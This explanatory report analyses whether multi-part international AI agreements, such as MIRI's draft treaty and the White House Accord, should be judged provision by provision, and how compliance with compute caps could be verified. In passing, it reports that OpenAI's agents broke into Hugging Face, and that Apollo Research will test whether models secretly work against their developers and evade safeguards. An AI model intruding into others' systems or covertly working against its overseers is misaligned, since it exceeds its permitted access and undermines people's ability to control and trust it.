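# Judging multi-part AI agreements: provision by provision or as a whole

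## What does it mean to judge an AI agreement part by part?

An agreement on advanced AI usually contains several promises by states or companies about how they will build, test and release their most capable systems. A draft may limit the computing power used to build a model, require tests of the finished model, and restrict which models can be released to the public. An observer who wants to know whether the agreement works can judge each promise separately by asking whether the parties keep it, or can treat the promises as one bargain and ask whether that bargain holds. The choice affects how negotiators write the text, what inspectors look for, and what one side may do when the other cheats.

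Arms control negotiators faced the same problem long before AI. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that the talks failed to produce a full ban, and that the treaty reached later that year left out underground tests, the only category that required intrusive inspection. One can fairly describe that treaty as either most of a good agreement or the easy part of one.

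### Basic terms

A provision is one distinct obligation in an agreement that a party can keep or break. "Publish test results within 30 days" is a provision. "Cooperate in good faith on AI safety" hardly counts as one, because nobody could say when a party had broken it. A multi-part agreement has several provisions on different matters. A set of provisions forms a package if the parties must accept them together, or if the provisions can only remain in force together. A provision is separable if it keeps its effect, and the parties can still apply it fairly, when the others lapse.

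Training is the stage at which a developer makes a model, using software that repeatedly adjusts a very large number of internal values until the model performs well on its data. Compute is the computing power used to train a model or run it afterwards. Engineers count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times 10^25. If one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a training run gets 40 percent of that speed out of it, a hundred thousand such chips would need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece by researchers who argue that a pause in training is feasible, estimates that going well beyond the frontier models of 2026 would take hundreds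 of thousands of chips for months or years. The researchers concede that a small model on a single computer may be impossible to detect.

A compute cap is a limit on the FLOP that a developer may use in one training run. It differs from a compute threshold, which only marks the point at which extra duties begin. The best-known numbers in law are thresholds, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists several. Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, a general-purpose model counts as carrying "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and a Biden administration executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26. Treaty proposals generally start lower, between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Some add a second line above which only an international laboratory may build models, and a few add a third above which nobody may.

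All these numbers are proxies for danger. More training compute tends to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk, but the link is an observed pattern, and developers keep learning to get more capability from less compute. Proposals therefore usually include a review of the number. One draft sets a yearly review, while the researchers Heim and Koessler favor reviews as often as every couple of months.

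An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. An evaluator might ask a model a set of biology questions. Scholefield and colleagues describe a much more demanding design, taken from the researcher Righetti, which is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. The two tests support different conclusions. A model that cannot answer the questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them all may still be of little help to an attacker. Small changes in a test's wording can also change the result considerably, and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, has stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe.

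Deployment means putting a model to use. A company has deployed a model if it sells customers access to it or publishes the model's files for anyone to download. A deployment limit restricts which models a party may release or use, and how.

Verification means gathering and checking evidence on whether a party keeps a provision. Daley sketches how it might work for large training runs. Laboratories and the operators of big computing clusters would generate tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare these with chip inventories and request access to a site when the evidence pointed to cheating. Compliance means actually keeping the provision, and the available evidence may not show whether a party has done so.

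A breach is a failure to keep a provision. If a provision caps runs at 10^26 FLOP, a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP is a breach. Partial compliance can mean that a party keeps some provisions and not others, or that it keeps one provision incompletely, for instance by sharing test results on only four of its five models.

### Two states and three provisions

Consider two invented states, A and B, each home to companies that train frontier models, the most capable models of their day. The two governments agree that:

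1. neither will allow a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP (the compute cap);
2. outside evaluators will test every frontier model in both states and share the results with both governments (the evaluation provision);
3. neither will allow the deployment of a model that fails its evaluation (the deployment limit).

No real states have signed this text, and the figure of 10^26 was chosen for convenience. Even a text this short leaves much open. The cap applies to each run, so A could carry out ten runs of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay within it. It is also unclear what counts towards a run. Scholefield and colleagues note a disagreement over whether to count only the main stage of training or also later refinement and use of the model. If a company in A uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main stage and 2 × 10^25 on refinement, A has kept to the cap on the narrow count but exceeded it on the broader one.

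In the deployment limit, "fails" means that the test revealed a dangerous ability above a threshold that A and B set in advance. Specialists often use the word in the opposite sense, for a model that attempts a dangerous task and cannot do it.

States A and B make the promises, but companies train the models. In Daley's sketch, national law binds the laboratories, cloud providers and cluster operators, so a breach by A may begin with a company that A's government did not control, or did not try to control.

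### Four questions inside "piece by piece"

Someone who claims that A and B can treat their agreement piece by piece may mean any of four things.

- **Joining.** May a state accept only some of the parts? A might sign up to the cap and the evaluations and decline the deployment limit.
- **Verification.** Can inspectors check each part alone, without evidence that they obtain under the others?
- **Scoring.** Can an observer give A a mark for the cap that does not depend on how A treats its evaluators?
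- **Enforcement.** Can B answer a breach of one part within that part, and leave the other two provisions running?

A "yes" to one of these questions does not imply a "yes" to the others, as the deployment limit shows. A and B could easily write a text that lets a new member, state C, join by accepting the cap and the evaluations but not the deployment limit. This may or may not be wise, but nothing in the provision prevents it.

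Verification is harder to separate by provision. Anyone can see that a company in A has put a model on sale, but the sale is a breach only if the model failed its evaluation, and B learns of failures through the evaluation provision. If A stops sharing results, B can't tell whether any release in A broke the rule, even if it sees every one.

Once the evaluation results are available, an observer can score A on the deployment limit. The observer could report that A held back three of the four failed models, even without knowing whether A complied with the cap. The score uses evidence from the evaluation provision but measures only compliance with the deployment limit.

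It makes little sense for B to enforce the deployment limit by answering a forbidden release with a failed model of its own, since that would put a second dangerous model into the world without removing the first. B would more likely respond in another area, perhaps by withholding its own evaluation results or by taking measures like those Daley suggests for breaches of a compute agreement, which include tighter inspection and the suspension of reciprocal market access. So although the deployment limit is the provision a newcomer could most easily leave out, B can neither check it nor sensibly enforce it in isolation.

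Real arrangements can also treat joining and enforcement differently. The company xAI signed only one of the three chapters of the EU's code for general-purpose AI, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), it must still show by other means that it meets the legal duties behind the remaining two.

### The agreements of December 2026

Most existing agreements on advanced AI are voluntary or general. Companies have made pledges, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The EU has codes of practice that help companies show that they obey a binding law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of European states, has opened a framework convention on AI for signature. The United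 States and China have agreed to hold a dialogue and set up a channel for incidents, though it is not clear which incidents would qualify (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November, governments and companies endorsed a non-binding declaration in Paris on risk management, accountability and information sharing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* reports the complaint that nobody will follow it up. Campaigners have published draft treaties, including If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, in which the treaty's stability depends on verifying that all parties comply.

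None of these is a binding international agreement that caps training compute, requires outside evaluation or restricts deployment, and no such agreement appears to be in force. The Council of Europe convention would bind its parties, but its subject is human rights, democracy and the rule of law. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them by member states, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The closest thing to a binding cross-border rule is the EU AI Act, which applies throughout the Union and imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but leaves them free to exceed that figure.

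A binding AI treaty does not look near. President Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same article reports his understanding with Xi Jinping that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from their talks includes it. Negotiators who wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons have also had a recent setback, which Goldberg discusses with the UN specialist Renata Dwan in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*. Nobody can yet observe how a binding agreement like that of A and B fares in practice, so the arguments about it have to draw on drafts, voluntary and regional rules, and treaties about other things.

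### Is half an agreement better than none?

A common intuition is that partial progress is worth having. Suppose that A keeps the cap and shares its evaluation results but lets one failed model onto the market. B has a grievance, but A's training runs are still smaller than they would otherwise be, and B knows what A's models can do. Daley defends a modest bargain on similar grounds. If the United States and China only declared their large training runs in advance and accepted monitoring of them, the agreement would be weaker than a cap on capability, but the warning would reduce the harm from surprise, and both could go on developing.

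There is also a tactical argument for judging an agreement part by part. If an agreement must be complete and watertight, anyone who can think of a way to cheat can block it. Opponents of the full nuclear test ban pointed out that a state might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The effect was real, but how far a cheating state could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents could choose the assumptions most favorable to cheating and treat any remaining possibility of it as disqualifying.

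The opposing intuition is that a half-kept agreement can be worse than none. Suppose that A secretly breaks the cap while B keeps it, and that both share results on the models they admit to having. B has given A its test results, and without an agreement it might have trained larger models and watched A more closely. An observer who judges each provision separately might credit A with keeping two of the three, even though B would have done better with no agreement.

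This kind of harm can occur even without cheating. As training methods improve, a run that respects the cap may produce the capabilities the cap was meant to prevent. Daley adds that developers can gain new capabilities without a new training run by using more compute when a model is in use. B may then feel protected by a cap that no longer does much to limit capabilities. Late detection has a similar effect, because B gets no warning if it learns of a forbidden run only after A has trained and copied the model.

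Much of the disagreement depends on what B knows and what it loses by restraining itself. In the case of the secret run, B loses because it keeps to a cap that A has abandoned. If B discovers the run in the first week, it can lift its own cap, continue exchanging evaluation results, and still be better off than with no agreement. If B discovers the run a year later, or cannot rebuild the capacity it gave up, the case for partial agreement is much weaker.

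The purpose of the agreement matters just as much. After the partial test ban of 1963, both superpowers went on testing nuclear weapons underground. The ban achieved most of what a full ban would have for people who wanted radioactive fallout out of the air, but rather little for those who wanted to stop the development of new warheads. A and B could disagree in the same way about a cap that both of them keep while the other two provisions lapse. If A wanted slower development, it has much of what it bargained for. But if B wanted to keep dangerous models off the market, it has gained less, because the models are smaller but nobody has to test them.

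## When does one provision need another in order to work?

When one provision lapses, how much A and B lose depends on how it affected the others. Two provisions can be related in four ways.

Two provisions are independent if each achieves the same with or without the other. Suppose that countries A and B have agreed to cap the compute used in training runs, and they add a duty to label AI-generated images. If companies in A stop labelling, the cap limits training runs exactly as it did before. If A breaks the cap, the labels still help anyone who wants to know whether a photograph is real.

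Complementary provisions make each other more effective. For example, A could ban the sale of AI chips to a hostile state and also ban its own cloud companies from renting chips to that state over the internet. Either ban alone would do little, because the state could still rent or buy chips, whichever was allowed, but with both in force it would have to smuggle them.

Provisions are substitutes if one covers for the other's failure. A register of chip sales and a law protecting whistleblowers can each reveal a hidden data centre. If the register has many gaps, an engineer who works at the site may still report it.

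An enabling provision mainly makes another provision work or makes it checkable. A list of all the AI chips in A and their locations does not by itself make AI safer. It becomes useful once A has promised to limit what people do with the chips, because inspectors can use the list to see where to look.

### The removal test

To find out which relation holds, one can remove a provision, assume that the parties still comply with the rest, and ask what the rest achieves. Let v(P) be what provision P achieves alone, v(Q) what Q achieves alone, and v(P, Q) what they achieve together.

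| Relation | Comparison | Result of removing P |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | v(P, Q) = v(P) + v(Q) | Q achieves as much as before |
| Complementary | v(P, Q) is larger than v(P) + v(Q) | Q achieves less than before |
| Substitute | v(P, Q) is smaller than v(P) + v(Q) | Q still does much of the work of both |
| P enables Q | v(P) is close to zero, but v(P, Q) is larger than v(Q) | Q becomes hard to apply or to check |

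An enabling provision is therefore an extreme kind of complement, with little or no value alone. Nobody can measure v for a real treaty, so the comparisons are useful only for working out which questions to ask.

The test can mislead when two provisions are close substitutes. Each looks dispensable because the agreement works almost as well without it, but a negotiator who strikes out both will lose what they jointly protected, so it is worth testing the removal of pairs as well as single provisions. The tester also has to decide first what the agreement is for.

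### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, released a draft agreement in November 2025. The draft suits the test because it has a clear purpose and many connected parts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it can be done safely, which may take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would run the agreement. Readers who think the danger is exaggerated can still ask which parts the plan needs.

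Its main provisions are these:

1. Training thresholds: nobody may carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors and may use only training methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. Chip consolidation: within 120 days, each party puts every cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
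3. Chip-use verification: inspectors continuously check what the chips in these facilities are doing.
4. Research restrictions: parties ban or supervise research that would make training far more efficient, spread it over many small sites, or produce better AI chips.
5. Export controls: parties track new AI chips from the factory onwards and normally refuse to sell them to states outside the agreement.

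Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses. The upper threshold is slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

Without the training thresholds, inspectors would still know where the chips are and what they are running, but the draft would not limit the size of training runs. The draft also contains a general promise not to develop superintelligence, but that promise would be hard to apply alone because nobody can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. The thresholds avoid this problem because the draft has parties assume that anyone who exceeds them without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. Without them, B would have to show what A's engineers were trying to build.

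The research restrictions would also be harder to enforce. Inspectors who review a medium-sized run can notice an unfamiliar training method, which would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. If no run needed approval, inspectors would lose this chance to detect it.

Without consolidation, the thresholds would still be law, but inspectors would not know where all the chips were. How much this matters depends on the size of the hidden cluster. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 would take about 12 days and 100 just under four months. Intelligence agencies alone would therefore probably catch the largest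 projects, but might miss a cluster that could easily break the cap.

Consolidation has no good substitute yet, but that could change if engineers built reliable monitoring into the chips themselves. Inspectors could then supervise a chip wherever it was. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring might take another two to five years to develop.

If the parties drop chip-use verification but keep consolidation, inspectors will know where the chips are but not whether a given cluster is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. In such cases, the draft already requires the owner to switch the chips off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off. So the thresholds could still be enforced without chip-use verification, but only if the parties also gave up the lawful uses of those chips. Much of the value of verification is that it lets people keep using the AI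 they already have.

Removing the export controls would make little difference inside the coalition at first, but states outside it could buy the chips and train whatever they liked. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An American-Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would probably gain a couple of years. So the remaining provisions would still gain some time, but less if outsiders could import chips freely. States would also have less reason to join, since one attraction of membership is access to chips.

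Export controls and consolidation complement each other. Tracking every new chip would not prevent anyone from training on old ones, and a complete inventory of old chips would soon be out of date if new ones could be shipped anywhere. Other parts of the draft are closer to substitutes. The draft does not require parties to register every sale of a single chip, partly because Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to help expose illegal clusters.

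These are the drafters' own estimates, and people who want a whole package have a motive to find every part of it necessary. The arithmetic on hidden clusters supports their estimate for consolidation fairly well. Their estimate that an outsider would need a couple of years to catch up is much rougher, because it assumes that rivals would stay about as far behind as they are now.

Although these provisions are connected, Scher and colleagues expect different agreements to cover different aspects of their plan. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version of the text, contains the same remark. Both cite nuclear weapons as the precedent. States set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, under a statute of 1956. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, followed in 1970, and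 the START treaty on American and Soviet arsenals in 1991. The Non-Proliferation Treaty nevertheless relies on IAEA inspectors. Provisions in separate documents can depend on each other as much as provisions in the same one, so the removal test should cover everything the parties have agreed, across all documents.

### A compute cap without research limits

Removing the research restrictions has a slower effect. Every party may keep the cap perfectly, but better training methods gradually wear it down.

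We can measure the erosion in effective compute, the FLOP a developer would have needed for the same result with the methods available when the cap began. If algorithms become r times as efficient each year, a fixed cap of C FLOP allows C × r^t effective FLOP after t years. Under the draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP, the effective compute of the largest lawful run grows as follows.

| Years after the cap begins | Effective FLOP at r = 3 | Effective FLOP at r = 6 |
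|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.16 × 10^26 |

After three years, the cap allows 27 times the original effective compute at the lower rate and 216 times at the higher rate. At the lower rate, a training run within the cap would roughly match DeepSeek-V3 after one year.

The rate of three is an average over past language models from Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which Scher and colleagues cite. The rate of six is hypothetical. It shows how sensitive the result is to the yearly rate, since doubling that rate multiplies the three-year total by eight.

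The average also hides sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The parties have time to react to steady erosion, but a jump of that size might come with little warning.

The past rate may also not hold under a cap, because developers achieved it while they were free to run ever larger experiments. A cap might slow the research by making such experiments illegal, or speed it up by making efficiency the main lawful way to build a better model. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

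The erosion also affects runs that nobody supervises. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval under the draft, could match what a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP did at the start after a little over four years. If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take about two and a half years. After three years at the lower rate, a cluster of 16 H100s, small enough to stay outside the declared facilities, would need 27 days to produce a result that once took it two years.

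Lowering the cap as methods improve can substitute for research limits, but not for long. The draft lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds at once in an emergency, and the change lasts 30 days unless the governing council approves it for longer. To hold effective compute constant for three years at the lower rate, the parties would have to cut the cap from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP and shrink the largest unmonitored cluster from 16 H100s to less than one. Scher and colleagues expect any tolerable inspection system to survive only a few years of such cuts, because ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

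Research limits without a cap would fail in a different way, because developers limited to today's methods could still use them on a much larger scale. Sevilla and Roldán (2024) found that the training compute of frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

Suppose serious danger begins at 1,000 times the effective compute of today's largest runs, a number chosen only for the example. If compute grows fourfold each year and efficiency threefold, developers would cross that line in about 2.8 years. They would take 6.3 years if a cap froze only compute at today's level, and 5 years if research limits froze only efficiency. With both provisions in force, they would never cross it unless someone found an entirely new way of building AI.

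The cap alone provides three and a half extra years, a substantial gain for someone who wants delay. Neither the cap nor research limits alone would be enough for someone who wants to stay below the line indefinitely. Scher and colleagues are in the second group. They admit that restricting research is controversial and say they don't like the idea, but they have little choice because they want a halt that lasts decades.

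### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is much shorter and asks for much less. It fits on one page and is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign.

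Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls: the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and makes sure that they do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team: staff check whether the controls work and have problems fixed.
3. An external auditor or evaluator: an outside body assesses whether the controls work.
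4. A board committee: independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from the team and the auditor, and see that the company fixes what they find.

The last three layers cannot work without the first, a company's internal controls. If there were none, the internal team would have nothing to check, the external auditor would have nothing to assess, and the board committee would receive reports about controls that did not exist.

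But a company can watch its models for dangerous abilities and keep those models out of other people's systems without an auditor or a board committee. AI developers ran their own evaluations and published safety assessments before the Accord. If the last three layers disappeared, the controls might work just as well, but outsiders would have to trust the company's own account of them.

The last three are therefore enabling provisions. They can partly substitute for one another, because an auditor may find a fault that the internal team missed or chose not to report. The committee is less able to replace the auditor or the internal team, because it depends on their reports.

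So the Accord is about as useful as the controls in its first layer, and the text leaves most of the detail to the companies. Business Standard notes that it sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. The signatories promise to meet regularly and develop standards. Until those standards exist, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company's controls work as designed even if the design requires very little.

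The White House set up an AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. Its members met the accord's signatories on 3 December and agreed on a set of deadlines, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls into practice. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee meet by then.

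On this timetable the auditors may arrive a month before the minimum standards. That gap does little harm, since auditors need time to learn how a company works. But if the standards slipped by a year, auditors doing the first audits could only check each company against its own rules.

OpenAI has gone further than hiring a single auditor. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour of AI models. OpenAI says this work supports its commitments under the Accord. But the company was under political pressure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, so the Accord may not be the main reason for the agreements.

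Three of the four evaluators will check OpenAI's own controls. Apollo will test whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would catch them. METR will assess monitoring and alignment (whether models do as they should) during one of OpenAI's largest training efforts. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. The fourth, Goodfire, will help analyse and debug models while OpenAI trains them. ITPro reports that Goodfire will publish its findings, but that they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to improving OpenAI's controls than to auditing them.

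### When part of an agreement still helps

A defender of partial measures can accept all these dependencies and reply that an incomplete agreement may still gain time or build institutions. MIRI's own plans partly allow for this. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that states might prefer smaller steps that keep open the option of halting AI research later, but it does not recommend them because it holds that the situation is already out of hand.

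The value of extra time depends on how much people need. In the example above, a cap without research limits gained three and a half years. Some researchers think a pause of a few years could be enough if AI systems did much of the safety research themselves. Scher and colleagues grant that such a plan might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble. The two sides could agree on every number in the example and still disagree about whether the cap was worth signing.

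Time is also less useful if the missing provision becomes harder to add, which makes research limits a bad thing to postpone. If the parties signed a cap now and added research limits three years later, the limits could stop further gains in efficiency, but researchers would still know the methods they had already published. The cap would therefore remain 27 times looser than when it began, unless the parties also lowered it. If they postponed the chip inventory instead, more chips would spread to more places, but inspectors could still look for them.

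The argument about institutions is strongest for enabling provisions, even though they achieve little alone. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade when the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new work, so the treaty's drafters did not have to invent an inspectorate. An inventory of AI chips could help in the same way. It would restrain nobody by itself, but a later cap could start without the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for finding the chips.

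The Accord could build institutions too. Its text mentions that governments may later turn its measures into law, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it a starting point for industry standards, as Hindustan Times reports. By the time legislators consider such a law, the companies might have experienced auditors and directors who are used to asking about safety. That would help if the law gave those auditors a demanding standard to apply, but it would do harm if it led legislators to decide that companies with auditors didn't need the law.

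## Can compliance with each provision be verified separately?

The removal test assumes that the parties comply with whatever provisions remain. But B has to find out whether A complies, and evidence about one provision may be of little use without evidence about another. How hard a provision is to verify depends largely on whether it requires something or forbids it. A can prove that it tested a model by letting B watch the test, but to prove that nobody in A trained an oversized model, it has to convince B that no such training happened anywhere in the country.

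### The compute cap

Inspectors need to check that no training run in A used more than 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company in A declares a run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors confirm the figure from its records. This verifies the declared run, but it doesn't show whether any undeclared runs exceeded the limit.

Even if B knows where A's chips are, it can't verify the training cap without knowing what they were used for. Suppose A declares that a cluster of 100,000 H100s spent three months answering customers' questions. If the cluster was actually training a model at 40 percent of full speed, it did about three times as much computing as the cap allows. B has to rule this out for every cluster of that size. To check a rule on training, inspectors therefore have to learn something about all other large-scale uses of compute, including uses that the agreement doesn't restrict.

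Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their approach on this point. They propose compute accounting, in which inspectors try to show that permitted activities explain all the large-scale compute in a country. By "large-scale" they mean roughly what thousands of advanced AI chips can do in several months. Whoever owns or uses that much compute declares what they own and what they ran on it, and inspectors check four things:

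- **Accuracy:** the declared work took place as described.
- **Compliance:** the declared work obeys the rules, for instance because each run stayed under the cap.
- **Undeclared use:** the declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- **Undeclared clusters:** there are no other large clusters that could have broken the rules.

If all four hold, A cannot have broken the rules on a large scale. If one check is weak, the others can't make up for it, because a cheat will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose inspectors have a 90 percent chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden cluster. B's chance of catching A is about 20 percent. Baker and colleagues treat this as an approximation, since it ignores small violations of several kinds that add up to a large one.

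### Six layers of verification

Inspectors could carry out these checks in several ways, which Baker and colleagues group into six layers:

1. Security features in AI chips: the chips keep signed records of the work they have done.
2. Network taps: separate devices log the data that passes between chips, and analysts compare the logs with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors: meters record physical signs such as power use. Inspectors re-run samples of the declared work on computers they trust and check whether all of it adds up to the total that the meters suggest.
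4. Whistleblower programs: employees have a protected way to report violations.
5. Interviews: inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. National intelligence: each state uses its own spies and technical surveillance.

Each layer includes a method for all four checks, so a complete version of any one layer could in principle be enough on its own. Using several layers would be safer, because if three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, they would together miss only one violation in eight. That independence is doubtful for whistleblowing and interviews, since both work less well when the few people who know about a violation are loyal.

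The layers that rely on people could start soonest, because they need no new hardware and governments have long experience with them. Many people also work on each frontier model and are potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding the staff who build and maintain data centres. These numbers could shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

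Security features in the chips would show most clearly what a chip did, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the features in current chips would withstand a determined state. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing chips and design these devices for security alone. But the devices measure a chip from outside, so their estimates have wider margins of error, and precise coverage might take one device for every chip.

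Researchers have only begun to test such sensors against operators who try to hide training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current that a single Nvidia chip drew over 23.4 hours. A statistical model fitted only to permitted work flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches in which the chip was training, even when the training was disguised. However, the test covered only one chip running a small AI model, and the method fails without a reliable recording of permitted work for comparison. Measuring how much computing took place is harder. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that power readings alone put only a loose limit on the amount, and that the limit is much tighter when inspectors can also re-run the declared work.

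In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods and concludes that the ones a treaty needs most are the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but each company's cover only its own machines. A secure meter inside each chip would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough. Regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have so far relied on developers' own compute figures, which they have no independent technical way to check.

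### The chips that nobody declares

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set out three goals for inspectors: to locate AI compute, to verify that known compute is not being used for a large training run, and to verify that the results of model evaluations are authentic. The cap depends on the first two goals together, because checking how known compute is used achieves little unless inspectors can also locate compute.

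Suppose the world has 10 million H100-equivalents, meaning enough AI chips of all types to match the computing power of 10 million H100s. Each can perform 990 teraFLOP, or 9.9 × 10^14 operations, per second. Owners declare 95 percent of them, and inspectors verify that nobody uses the declared chips for a forbidden run. The other 5 percent, 500,000 H100-equivalents, belong to a project in A and train one model for 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, so that each performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations per second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and the total comes to:

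500,000 × 3.96 × 10^14 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

This is about 15 times the cap of 10^26. The project exceeds the cap on its sixth day, even though every declared site passes inspection and every inspector's report is true. If A hid only a tenth as many chips, it would still exceed the cap by 50% over the same 90 days.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from being misused, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors who have a chip in front of them can always switch it off as a last resort, and new chips come from so few factories that authorities can track them from the start. Authorities have no such starting point for a hidden cluster, and the smaller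 it is, the more it looks like an ordinary commercial building.

Koopmanschap and Barten, like the drafters at MIRI, expect detection to become harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Larger facilities are still mostly detectable, chiefly from satellite images, if nobody tries to conceal them. In the data they use, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, which is about what 10,000 H100s draw, and missed all four smaller ones. They admit that the threshold rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. They can't rule out that a state could hide a facility of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

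Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the AI industry, have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that further work could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips, or about 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. The share in the example is therefore not far-fetched. But a chip without a known owner need not belong to a secret project, and a million such chips are unlikely to all belong to the same one.

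These figures are fairly encouraging for a cap of 10^26. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to reach it, which gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies some time to expose the training run. The same chips would reach a cap of 10^25 in a month. A lower cap restrains developers more, but it also means that smaller hidden clusters could break it. It is also becoming more feasible to train one model across several sites, which is one reason Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres.

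A worldwide total for the declared chips would be far too imprecise for inspectors to notice a forbidden run. In the example, the 9.5 million declared H100-equivalents would perform about 2.9 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at the same utilisation, and a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP is about a third of one percent of that. In a single data centre with 100,000 H100s, the same run would take up roughly a third of the computing done in those 90 days. So inspectors need accounts for each large site, and they need to know which sites could work together.

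### The evaluation duty

Compliance with the evaluation provision requires both that the results A shares are authentic and that they cover every frontier model in A.

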